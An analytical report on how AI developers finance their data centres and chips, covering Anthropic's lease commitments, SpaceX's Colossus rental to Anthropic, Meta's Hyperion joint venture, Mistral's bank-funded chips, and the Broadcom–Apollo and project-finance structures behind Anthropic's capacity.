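The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total, assuming the total includes the SpaceX deal at its maximum. Direct accounts for 18% of the commitments if it includes only Broadcom, and 46% if it also includes everything in the last row.

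In its first confidential draft, Anthropic planned to list leases of real estate and equipment separately, according to National Law Review. In the public version, it instead sorted them into finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, and operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent.

Part of the last row can still be worked out from the filing's table of obligations, which totals $320.0 billion, including $313.8 billion of purchase commitments. The three big cloud companies' minimums make up $276 billion of that total, so the other $44 billion or so must be other purchases and a few leases already under way. Subtracting that $44 billion from the last row leaves about $208 billion, presumably for leases that haven't begun. These are probably for buildings. All the named suppliers' contracts end by 2036, so something else must account for the payments that run to 2045, and a 20-year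 lease like the one in Kentucky would explain them.

The two amounts also pay for similar capacity. At the price of Anthropic's first chip lease, $161 billion pays for about 4.7 gigawatts of TPUs. At Kentucky's rent, $208 billion pays for 4.4 gigawatts of buildings for 20 years. The match could be partly luck, because $208 billion would pay for more capacity on River Bend's cheaper, shorter terms, and the TPUs may also be cheaper than the first lease suggests. But it would be odd for Anthropic to lease several gigawatts of chips without securing buildings to house them.

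On this reading, Direct is worth about $369 billion, or 41% of the total. Another 54% goes to companies that will run the machines themselves, including 31% to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The remaining 5% could belong to either group.

Fortune gives a much lower figure for Direct, $125.2 billion of rent over five years. This probably covers only chips, and is probably part of Broadcom's $161.2 billion. The other $36 billion would then be the first TPU lease, which investors financed with $34.5 billion of debt. Vaughan gives a much higher figure, $530 billion of "data center leasing deals". That may include capacity from companies such as Nscale, because accountants can treat a contract for particular machines as a lease even when the supplier runs them.

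### How far has reliance on the cloud companies fallen?

It has hardly fallen when measured by what is running today. Purchase commitments make up all but $6.2 billion of the table's $320.0 billion total, and the rest is presumably all the leases that had begun by 30 September, including offices. Even if that $6.2 billion were entirely for TPUs, it would pay for less than 200 megawatts of the more than 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic expected to have in 2026.

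Google, Amazon and Microsoft's share of Anthropic's future commitments has barely changed on a like-for-like basis. Among the same six suppliers, it went from 49% in the September draft to 48% five weeks later. Their share of all the commitments reported fell from 49% of $518 billion to 31% of $895.4 billion, but the later total covers more kinds of contract. Anthropic's minimum purchases grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $313.8 billion nine months later, mostly from these three companies.

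A cloud contract and a dedicated site also differ less than they appear to in the table. Amazon has built a campus called Rainier to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic has the campus largely to itself, but Amazon owns and runs the machines.

Anthropic should rely less on cloud suppliers from 2027, as the leased buildings fill up. Parekh gives its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. The figures in The Indian Express are lower, perhaps because they include only the power available to the computers. If Anthropic reaches 15 gigawatts and all the TPUs it is leasing through Broadcom are running by then, Direct will provide 30% to 40% of its computing power. Anthropic would still rent most of the rest, but it could lose any one cloud supplier without losing most of its capacity.

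Anthropic would find it harder to do without Google, whose TPUs it gets through both the Broadcom leases and Google's own cloud contract. The two total $282 billion, nearly a third of everything Anthropic has promised to pay, and the later TPU capacity would raise that share to about two-fifths. AMD offers an alternative for Anthropic's own sites, with the first machines due in 2027, but that agreement is worth only about an eighth as much as Broadcom's.

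## What happens when a developer owns its data centres outright?

Three other developers have gone further towards ownership than OpenAI or Anthropic. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in February 2026, has two large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, owns more AI chips than OpenAI rents. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, has borrowed from banks to buy its own chips. All three still depend on other people's money or property. SpaceX built so much more data-centre capacity than it needed for its own models that it rented about half of it to Anthropic.

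### Building Colossus in months

xAI put its first data centre, Colossus 1, in an existing factory in Memphis. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first 100,000 Nvidia chips were running within 122 days. At Colossus 2, the first 110,000 chips, of a newer type, took 91 days, and another 110,000 took 64. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt site. The comparison is generous to SpaceX, because xAI did not have to put up the factory. But Crusoe took about 12 months over the first two buildings at Abilene, so xAI was fast by any standard. By June 2026 the two sites together supplied about a gigawatt of computing power.

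xAI also saved time by generating its own electricity. It brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and added large batteries made by Tesla. The turbines led to its main local dispute. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil-rights group NAACP, counted as many as 35 of them near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. It argued that xAI was running them without the air permits that federal law requires, while the county had treated them as exempt because they were temporary. The county health department then issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Opponents have made the same complaint about turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which supply Colossus 2. SpaceX has pledged to pay for any new grid equipment its data centres need, which protects local electricity bills but does nothing about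 the air.

Borrowing was expensive for xAI while it was a separate company. In June 2025 it raised $5 billion of debt, $4 billion at a fixed 12.5% and $1 billion at 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. In March 2026, a month after merging with xAI, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan at 0.75 to 1.75 points above the same benchmark, and used it to repay xAI's debt and some older loans. The rate was lower because the new lenders could rely on the whole of SpaceX, not because Colossus had become a safer investment. SpaceX's satellite internet business alone made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

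SpaceX says that it owns and operates Colossus, but it leases some of the computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Three leases commit SpaceX's subsidiaries to pay Valor a total of $20.2 billion. For comparison, SpaceX's AI division spent $20.5 billion on property and equipment between January 2025 and March 2026. The two sums probably overlap, because in November 2025 xAI sold about $4.5 billion of equipment and leased it back, which raised cash immediately but committed it to years of rent. Even so, SpaceX does not own a large part of the equipment in these data centres. It paid Valor $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026, or about $480 million a month, and it owes that rent whether or not it uses the equipment.

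### How SpaceX came to rent to a rival

In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Three months later he let Anthropic have all of Colossus 1. He wrote that he had met Anthropic's staff and that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He added that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

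That does not fully explain the deal, because a developer with plenty of customers would have used Colossus 1 to run its finished models for them. Musk also said his company did not need all of its capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, and the figures support him. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had at least a million. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division took in $818 million, including advertising on the social network X, while Anthropic took in roughly $4.5 billion. xAI therefore had perhaps 60% of Anthropic's computing power and less than a fifth of its revenue.

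Anthropic expanded the deal within weeks. By the time SpaceX published the terms, the rental covered about 325,000 chips. Anthropic had said Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, so the other 105,000 or so were at Colossus 2, where they would need about 200 megawatts. That brings the rental to about 500 megawatts, half of what the two sites supplied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic was paying about $30 million per megawatt-year, nearly twice Nscale's price.

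SpaceX got an excellent price for machines it could spare. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI division lost $2.5 billion, after allowing for the chips' loss of value, and spent $7.7 billion on new property and equipment. Anthropic's rent of $3.75 billion a quarter would more than cover a loss of that size, but not that much spending.

Under the original agreements, either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told investors that this let it earn money from the machines while keeping the option to take them back for its own models. But if Anthropic had left at the first opportunity, SpaceX would have collected at most $7.5 billion. At Epoch AI's average price for a complete data centre, 500 megawatts would cost about $22 billion to build. SpaceX needed Anthropic to stay for about a year and a half to recover that cost, and longer if electricity and staff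 are included.

### From spare machines to a business

Anthropic and SpaceX kept enlarging the deal until October. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the monthly payment will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Three years at that rate come to $112 billion, and payments during 2026 would account for the rest of the $120.5 billion maximum.

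SpaceX began with machines it did not need and has become something close to a neocloud. The extra capacity can't all come from spare machines. At the original price per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month would buy more than 1.2 gigawatts, which is more than both sites supplied in June. Unless the price has risen a great deal, SpaceX must now be building largely for Anthropic. It planned to add at least 220,000 chips at Colossus 2, and Musk said in May that he was discussing similar deals with other companies, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

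This makes SpaceX dependent on one unnamed customer, reportedly Anthropic, which provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The periods in which Anthropic cannot cancel end in January and March 2027. It can then leave with 90 days' notice, so its last payments could fall due between spring and the end of June. SpaceX can therefore count on less than $19 billion from Anthropic after 2026, although the headline figure is more than six times that.

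Anthropic also has reason to worry, because its landlord is a competitor and can end the contract with the same 90 days' notice. Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, but it still has to run them on that competitor's machines.

SpaceX has also tried to secure users for its computing power. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX decides not to buy, it owes Cursor $10 billion in fees. Cursor's customers, who write software all day, would keep Colossus in steady use, and their data would help to train Grok, xAI's model.

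SpaceX's experience is weak evidence that owning too much capacity is safe. xAI built more than Grok needed, and the excess could be rented out at a high price because of a shortage. Anthropic was turning customers away and would pay almost any price for machines already running. At Nscale's price, the same 500 megawatts would have earned about $8 billion a year instead of $15 billion. Without a tenant, SpaceX would have earned nothing from them and still owed Valor its rent. But a developer that had rented 500 megawatts too many on a take-or-pay contract would have been no safer, and it might have needed its supplier's permission to sublet the machines.

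### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta has long built and owned its data centres, and it has far more money than xAI had. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total. Yet for Hyperion, its largest project, Meta chose to own only a fifth of the buildings.

Meta's Hyperion campus is in Richland Parish, in rural Louisiana. Meta announced the site in December 2024 and expected construction to continue until 2030. It planned for more than two gigawatts at first and eventually as many as five. In October 2025 it put the campus into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl, the investment firm that also part-owns the Abilene buildings. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment.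 Meta supplies the chips separately.

Most of the $27 billion comes from bonds sold to investors, of which PIMCO is the largest. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in cash when the deal closed. It manages the construction and will manage the property afterwards, so it keeps most of the day-to-day control despite giving up most of the ownership.

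Meta will rent the whole campus from the venture. Each lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it repeatedly. Bond investors would not normally lend for more than 20 years when the tenant may leave after four, so Meta gave the venture a capped residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation.

In a hypothetical case, Meta leaves after eight years, when the guaranteed value is $20 billion. If another company would pay $22 billion for the campus, Meta owes nothing. If AI companies have stopped expanding and the campus would sell for only $12 billion, Meta owes the $8 billion difference, provided the limit on its payment is at least that high.

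### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

The venture owes the $27 billion. Under US accounting rules, Meta would have to count that debt as its own if it had both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's results and a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta clearly has a share of the losses, through its 20% stake and the guarantee, but it concluded that it does not have the power because it shares control with Blue Owl's funds.

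Accounting rules treat the lease and the guarantee separately. A tenant's lease liability covers only the years it is reasonably certain to stay, so Meta can record four years' rent for Hyperion instead of 20. For the guarantee, Meta has to include only what it will probably have to pay.

These judgements are in tension. If Meta will almost certainly stay for 20 years, there is a good case for recording 20 years of rent. If it may well leave after four, a payment under the guarantee becomes more likely. Meta can reply that it does not know whether it will stay, and that a campus with several gigawatts of electricity should be easy to sell. That is reasonable while electricity is scarce. But Meta is most likely to leave when it has too much computing capacity, and other companies would probably have too much at the same time, which would make the campus harder to sell.

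Keeping the debt separate costs Meta roughly $270 million a year. The $27 billion of bonds pay about 6.6% interest, around a percentage point more than Meta was paying on its own long-term bonds that autumn. In return, Meta reports less debt and has the right to leave.

Hyperion is one of Meta's many leases. In 2026 The Next Web reported that Meta had $279 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic had $321.4 billion at the end of June, but Meta can afford its leases much more easily. Meta's total is about 1.4 times its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion, while Anthropic's is almost five times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Meta's total probably includes only the first four years of Hyperion's rent, so it would understate what Meta will pay if it stays longer.

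Meta has a use for spare machines that xAI did not have. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and the other half for frontier AI. If its chatbots disappointed, Meta could move many of the chips to advertising, which funds the rest of the company. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta could also sell computing power to others if it built too much. At the time, though, Meta was short of computing power. It had 2.3 million H100-equivalents but could not install its own chips fast enough, so it had signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

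### Mistral and European independence

Mistral operates on a far smaller scale. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including BNP Paribas and the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, to pay for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a 44-megawatt site in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral had announced the site about a year earlier and expected it to open in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX installed eight times as many chips of the same type at Colossus 2 in 64 days.

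Based on SpaceX's figures for those chips, Mistral's will need about 28 megawatts. At Epoch AI's average prices, that much computing equipment costs around $830 million, so the loan probably covers most of it. Eclairion, a French company that hosts computers for others, developed the site. Mistral leases the building directly and owns the chips inside, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does on any comparable scale.

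Mistral announced a second project in February 2026, a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden with the data-centre company EcoDataCenter, due to open in 2027. It aimed to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, less than Anthropic rented from SpaceX in the first week of their deal.

Mistral's case for having its own machines rests more on who can give orders to their operator than on cost. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require an American company to hand over data even if it is stored in Europe. A French ministry or bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may worry about this, or that the US government might one day order Amazon to cut off its access. Anthropic has said that its customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing power in their own region, and it is adding some in Europe through Amazon. But location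 alone does not remove these risks, because both companies are American. Mistral is a European company, so it can offer customers a European supplier as well as data centres in Europe.

Mistral is still only partly independent of the United States, because its chips come from Nvidia and the US government can restrict their export. But chips it has already installed would keep working if relations with Washington deteriorated, whereas an American supplier could end a cloud service at once. Mistral would have several years to find replacements. Some customers that fear a sudden loss of service may pay extra for this protection.

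Selling to those customers also gives Mistral a use for spare capacity. Besides selling its models, it rents computing power to European companies and public bodies through a service called Mistral Compute. Mistral planned this from the start, whereas SpaceX found its tenant only after building more capacity than it needed.

### Speed, control, money and resale

| | SpaceX: Colossus | Meta: Hyperion | Mistral: Bruyères-le-Châtel |
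|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First clusters in 122 and 91 days, in existing buildings | Announced December 2024; construction until 2030 | A little over a year from announcement to planned opening |
| Control | Runs the sites and much of their power supply; leases some of the chips | Manages the campus and supplies the chips; owns 20% of the buildings | Owns the chips; another company provides the building |
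| Cost of capital | 12.5% as xAI; 0.75–1.75 points above a benchmark rate as SpaceX | About 6.6% on the venture's bonds | $830 million bank loan, with a state bank among the lenders |
| Use for spare capacity | Rents to Anthropic, which can soon leave on 90 days' notice | Advertising; can leave after four years, subject to the guarantee | Rents to European customers |

xAI's speed came from its choice of buildings and power supply, and from its willingness to begin before it had settled the permits. A tenant could benefit from the same choices if its landlord made them. Meta has owned data centres for many years, and Hyperion is still following roughly the timetable of OpenAI's leased campuses.

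Owning data centres does not make borrowing cheap either. xAI's interest rate fell when a profitable company took over its debts, and Meta borrows cheaply because of its advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no second business like that. Anthropic has nevertheless leased chips through a deal that another company guarantees, and most of the deal's debt carries 5.75% interest. Investors charge more for Hyperion, but they are lending to it for much longer. A lab with a strong guarantor can therefore lease on better terms than xAI got as an owner.

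Owners have a clearer advantage when they have machines they don't need. SpaceX could offer Colossus 1 to Anthropic within months of moving its training elsewhere, and Meta can switch chips from chatbots to advertisements without asking anyone. A tenant can do the same only if its lease allows it. But the right to resell is worth most during a shortage, when an owner is least likely to have anything to spare. SpaceX was an exception because Grok had so few paying users at a time when Claude had more than Anthropic's existing capacity could serve. If demand for AI fell across the industry, SpaceX, Meta and Mistral would all be looking for tenants at once, and Anthropic might end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

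## How do lenders finance data centres for a tenant with little credit history?

SpaceX could borrow against its satellite business and Meta against its advertising business. Anthropic had no comparable business when it announced its $50 billion data-centre programme in November 2025. Its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders had little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year. Investors still lent almost all of the $50 billion, but they lent it to other companies.

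Lenders have used project finance, a common way to pay for power stations and toll roads. A new company borrows money to build or buy one asset and repays the loan with the income from that asset. When Anthropic is the tenant, the lenders mainly have to judge whether it will pay the rent on that data centre, and how much of the loan they would recover if it didn't. If they lent directly to Anthropic, they would have to judge the whole business, including its research spending and its competitors.

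### Buying the chips

In the chip deal, Anthropic agreed to rent more than a gigawatt of TPUs for five years, so someone else had to buy them. Broadcom, which supplies the chips in complete racks, disclosed in its quarterly report of 9 June 2026 that Apollo, a large investment firm, had taken over the agreements to buy the racks and lease them to a customer.

The buyer and landlord is AI XPV Platform, an SPV. Anthropic's rent covers the interest on the SPV's debt and gradually repays the principal. At the average interest rate of about 6% estimated earlier, equal instalments on the full $34.5 billion would come to $8.2 billion a year.

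Investors have committed the $34.5 billion but will release it in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion as the racks arrive. If Anthropic got into trouble after four stages, the lenders would have about $8.6 billion at risk, secured by racks that cost about the same, and could presumably withhold the rest. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027 and to finish soon afterwards, but Apollo described a "multi-year draw schedule", so the last stages may come later.

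The debt has three tranches, and a small amount of the owner's money ranks below them. The buyers and the owner's share in the table come from a Financial Times report that Li (李) relayed in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

| Layer | $ billion | Return | Who provided it | Does Broadcom cover losses? | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
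| A1 (senior) | 6.0 | 1 point above US government bonds | Banks | Yes | Before B |
| A2 (senior) | 24.0 | 5.75% | Insurers and other institutions | Yes | Before B |
| B (junior) | 4.5 | 8.5% | Not reported | No | After A1 and A2 |
| Equity | 0.8 | Whatever is left | Atlas SP, part of Apollo | No | Last |

The owner has put in only 2.3% of the $35.3 billion total, so the lenders could lose money if the assets fell in value by more than a few per cent, and AI chips are certain to lose value. The junior tranche gives the senior lenders, whose $30 billion is 85% of the total, some protection because it takes losses first. But without Broadcom's promise, the senior lenders would still be relying mostly on Anthropic to keep paying.

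Apollo has several roles in the deal. Its funds led what it calls "the largest private financing ever executed", Atlas SP owns the SPV, and Athene, its retirement-savings company, bought some of the A2 debt. If Apollo has misjudged Anthropic, both Apollo and the people whose retirement savings Athene manages could lose money.

### If Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Lenders receive the proceeds of any sale, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on the senior tranches.

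Suppose AI XPV Platform owes the full $34.5 billion and the racks sell for $20 billion. In the table, the two senior tranches are assumed to share the proceeds in proportion to their size.

| Tranche | Owed, $ billion | From the sale | From Broadcom | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A2 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **34.5** | **20.0** | **10.0** | **4.5** |

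Atlas SP would also lose its $0.8 billion. Without Broadcom, the senior lenders would lose $10 billion, a third of their money. If the contract puts A1 ahead of A2, all of Broadcom's $10 billion would go to A2, but the final losses would be the same.

Broadcom could afford to pay that much, since its operations brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in early May 2026. Its maximum exposure of $29 billion would be harder to cover, because it held $19.6 billion in cash and already had $66.7 billion of debt.

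The example is harsher than any likely outcome, because Anthropic should have repaid part of the debt on the first racks by the time the last ones arrive. After that the debt falls every year. If Anthropic pays in equal instalments and the tranches shrink at the same pace, AI XPV Platform will owe the senior lenders about $19 billion after two years. Broadcom would then have to pay only if the racks sold for less than 54% of their cost. That threshold falls to 37% after three years and 19% after four.

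A default in the first two years is therefore the main danger. TPUs might sell badly then, because they suit fewer users than Nvidia's chips. UA.News reported that Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA considers them riskier to lease to a new customer for that reason. Anthropic is also one of the few companies that can use a gigawatt of TPUs, so its default would remove one of the most likely buyers. Google could use them, but it might be the only serious bidder.

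### What is Broadcom's promise worth?

The A2 lenders accepted 5.75%, while the B lenders wanted 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points reflects both Broadcom's promise to the A2 lenders and their right to be repaid first when the racks are sold. In the example, the A2 lenders would have recovered two-thirds of their money without Broadcom, while the B lenders would have recovered nothing. The A2 lenders would therefore have accepted less than 8.5% without the promise. If they would have lent at 7%, the promise lowered their rate by 1.25 points and their repayment priority lowered it by 1.5.

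Nobody sold a senior tranche without Broadcom's support, so the true split is unknown and Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as an upper bound. That bound is fairly small in dollar terms. If the whole $34.5 billion had carried 8.5% interest, Anthropic's payments would have been about $565 million a year higher, or 7%.

AI XPV Platform sold the B debt at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, according to Li, so those lenders earn somewhat more than 8.5% and the real gap is a little wider than 2.75 points.

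More importantly, Apollo had to find buyers for only $4.5 billion of unsupported debt. To raise the whole amount that way, it would have had to sell nearly eight times as much, including to more cautious investors who might have wanted a higher rate or refused. Both senior tranches have private ratings in the middle of investment grade, while Anthropic's own bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Insurers generally have to hold more capital against debt rated that low, which limits how much of it they buy. The promise may have been worth no more than 2.75 points to an A2 lender, but without it Anthropic might not have got the chips at all.

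### Five buildings, five borrowers

Five sets of project companies used the same method to finance the buildings that will hold the chips. They borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity for Fluidstack to rent.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity, MW | Debt, $ billion | Debt per MW, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
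| Abernathy | A Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | **1,428** | **15.2** | **10.6** |

Investors lent this money before there were buildings to hold as security, relying on rent that would start only when each building was finished. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares the tenant to a retail chain that signs a lease in an unbuilt shopping centre. The developer then uses the signed lease to get a construction loan from a bank.

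Splitting the work between several developers saved time, because each already had some of the things that are slow to get, such as a power connection, permits and a construction team. It also keeps the debts separate, so if Cipher's site in the table failed, Hut 8's lenders would not share the loss. But all five loans still depend on Anthropic wanting the space and on Google's support if Fluidstack can't pay.

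River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than the other three. They may be more expensive to build, or their developers may have put in less of their own money. A smaller contribution from the developers would give lenders less protection if a building turns out to be worth less than it cost.

### Following the rent at Lake Mariner

The chain of payments is clearest at Lake Mariner, in New York State. TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings and borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice by five years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the machines. In normal times, Anthropic's money passes through Fluidstack and TeraWulf's project companies to the lenders.

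If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end the arrangement with a payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Google's promise applies whenever Fluidstack defaults, whatever the cause. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would probably default soon afterwards, because it would still owe rent on the buildings but have no income from them. If Fluidstack failed for another reason while Anthropic was financially sound, Google could take over the lease and Anthropic could presumably stay in the building.

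The Lake Mariner lenders get 7.75% on the loan for the buildings, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders get on the loan for the chips. This is surprising, because a building with a large power connection should still be useful in 20 years, and Google is at least as good a guarantor as Broadcom.

The most likely reason is that the buildings aren't finished. Google's support for each building begins only when its lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, which has promised to fund the project to completion. If TeraWulf ran out of money with half of the buildings unfinished, neither Fluidstack nor Google would owe anything on those buildings. The chip lenders avoid this problem because they release money as finished racks arrive. Epoch AI also points to the conditions and limits on Google's support. It can't separate these effects, because all of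 the Lake Mariner debt has some backing from Google.

Once the buildings are open, the rent should comfortably cover the debt payments. Repaying $3.2 billion at 7.75% over the ten years of the lease would take about $470 million a year, or $1.25 million per megawatt. If Fluidstack pays about the $1.9 million per megawatt that Hut 8 charges at its Texas site, the rent will be roughly one and a half times those payments. The high interest rate also does Anthropic little harm, since two percentage points of interest add about $0.1 million per megawatt-year, less than 1% of the estimated cost of a direct lease.

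### Owners with more of their own money at risk

Theseus Infrastructure, the venture that Macquarie announced in August 2026, is initially funded by its owners' equity instead of debt. It will find sites, develop and operate data centres designed for Anthropic, and lease them to the company long-term.

Equity protects lenders much as a guarantee does. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and sells for $800 million after the tenant defaults. If the owners put in 2% of the cost, as Atlas SP did with the chips, lenders are owed $980 million and lose $180 million unless a guarantor pays. If the owners put in 30%, the lenders recover all of their $700 million and the owners lose $200 million of their $300 million.

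Owners expect a higher return for taking that risk. If they want 12% and lenders want 6%, the average cost of money is 6.1% when equity covers 2% of the funding and 7.8% when it covers 30%. On a building that costs $10 million per megawatt, the difference is about $170,000 per megawatt each year, which Anthropic would pay in its rent.

Owners also keep the building when the lease ends, whereas lenders get only their interest and their money back. A pension fund or a sovereign investor may therefore accept a young company as a tenant if it thinks the land and the power connection will be valuable to somebody else later. A state investor such as GIC can wait a long time to realise any such value.

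Macquarie's funds and GIC have promised most of Theseus's equity, but Theseus may still borrow most of the money it needs. The partners announced no amounts, sites, capacity or dates, and they didn't mention a guarantor. Anthropic's own promise may have been enough for investors by August, or the partners may plan to arrange guarantees one site at a time.

### Selling shares

Anthropic also raises money by selling shares. It never has to repay this money, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. It sold $30 billion of shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record* (Smalera, 2026). By the time it published its prospectus in October, it had raised a total of $141 billion and still had $131 billion, as thezvi noted.

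Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion, according to a November 2026 report by the Associated Press. That was less than the $100 billion that Hindustan Times had mentioned as possible in October, but the terms were good. Anthropic gave up between 5% and 6% of the company, whereas in February it had given up almost 8% to raise $30 billion.

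If Anthropic bought data centres outright with $81 billion, it would get only 1.8 gigawatts at Epoch AI's average of $44 billion a gigawatt. If it used the money as a 20% deposit and borrowed the rest, it could buy about $400 billion worth, or 9 gigawatts. Anthropic can get a similar effect by renting, because landlords can borrow more easily when their tenant has a large cash reserve and is less likely to miss the rent.

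Cash from shareholders also gives Anthropic more choice, because it isn't tied to a supplier. The money arranged through AI XPV Platform pays only for racks built around Broadcom's chips. Anthropic can also pay some of its chip rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, but the 9% interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the flotation could give it more freedom over equipment and funding, UA.News reported.

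A company can't count on selling shares whenever it needs money, though. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. OpenAI has put off its flotation until 2027.

### Does a shortage of money limit growth?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI computing, at least if established companies are willing to back part of the risk. This is almost certainly right for Anthropic in late 2026. It had well over $100 billion in the bank but too few machines for its customers, so it was waiting for chips, buildings and electricity, not money. Its leases that had not yet begun grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of the year, so landlords and chip buyers were willing to sign, though some may still have to raise the money.

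The $50 billion programme is weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in future growth than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI calls it a good test because investors arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. That may be true of the money for the buildings, but Broadcom and Apollo completed the chip deal, which is 69% of the total, on 8 June. By then Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of more than $47 billion, up from $14 billion in February, so the chip lenders had already seen its revenue more than triple.

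Most of the lenders also had a promise from Broadcom or Google to fall back on, covering about $45 billion of the $49.7 billion. Only the lenders in the $4.5 billion B tranche, 9% of the total, agreed to rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests what happens without such a promise. It wanted to build its own sites, and lenders either refused or asked for much more interest than they would have charged Oracle. OpenAI was large enough to borrow. Its annualised revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026, when Anthropic's was $14 billion, but it lost far more money. Smalera relays a report that OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 was about 122% of its revenue of $5.7 billion, or roughly $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the whole first half was $693 million. OpenAI had also never built a data centre. The missing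 guarantor is probably the main reason lenders treated the two companies differently, because the loans for Anthropic's buildings also came before its large revenues, but OpenAI's losses must have made lenders more nervous.

OpenAI still got its computing power. Oracle signed the leases instead, and SB Energy later agreed to own other sites. Because OpenAI couldn't borrow, it gave up ownership of the sites and some control over them, and it may have lost time, but it kept growing. A partial exception is the 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene, which Oracle and OpenAI dropped partly over financing. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds better for the industry than for any one lab. A lab without a backer may have to accept whatever terms a stronger company offers.

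A shortage of backers could limit this kind of financing. Broadcom (2026) says that it and its partners intend the AI XPV programme to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost $690 billion. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, its maximum exposures would add up to $580 billion, or about 14 years of cash from its operations at the spring 2026 rate. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because the labs would be paying off early deals while later ones began. But it would still be far more than Broadcom could pay if several labs defaulted together.

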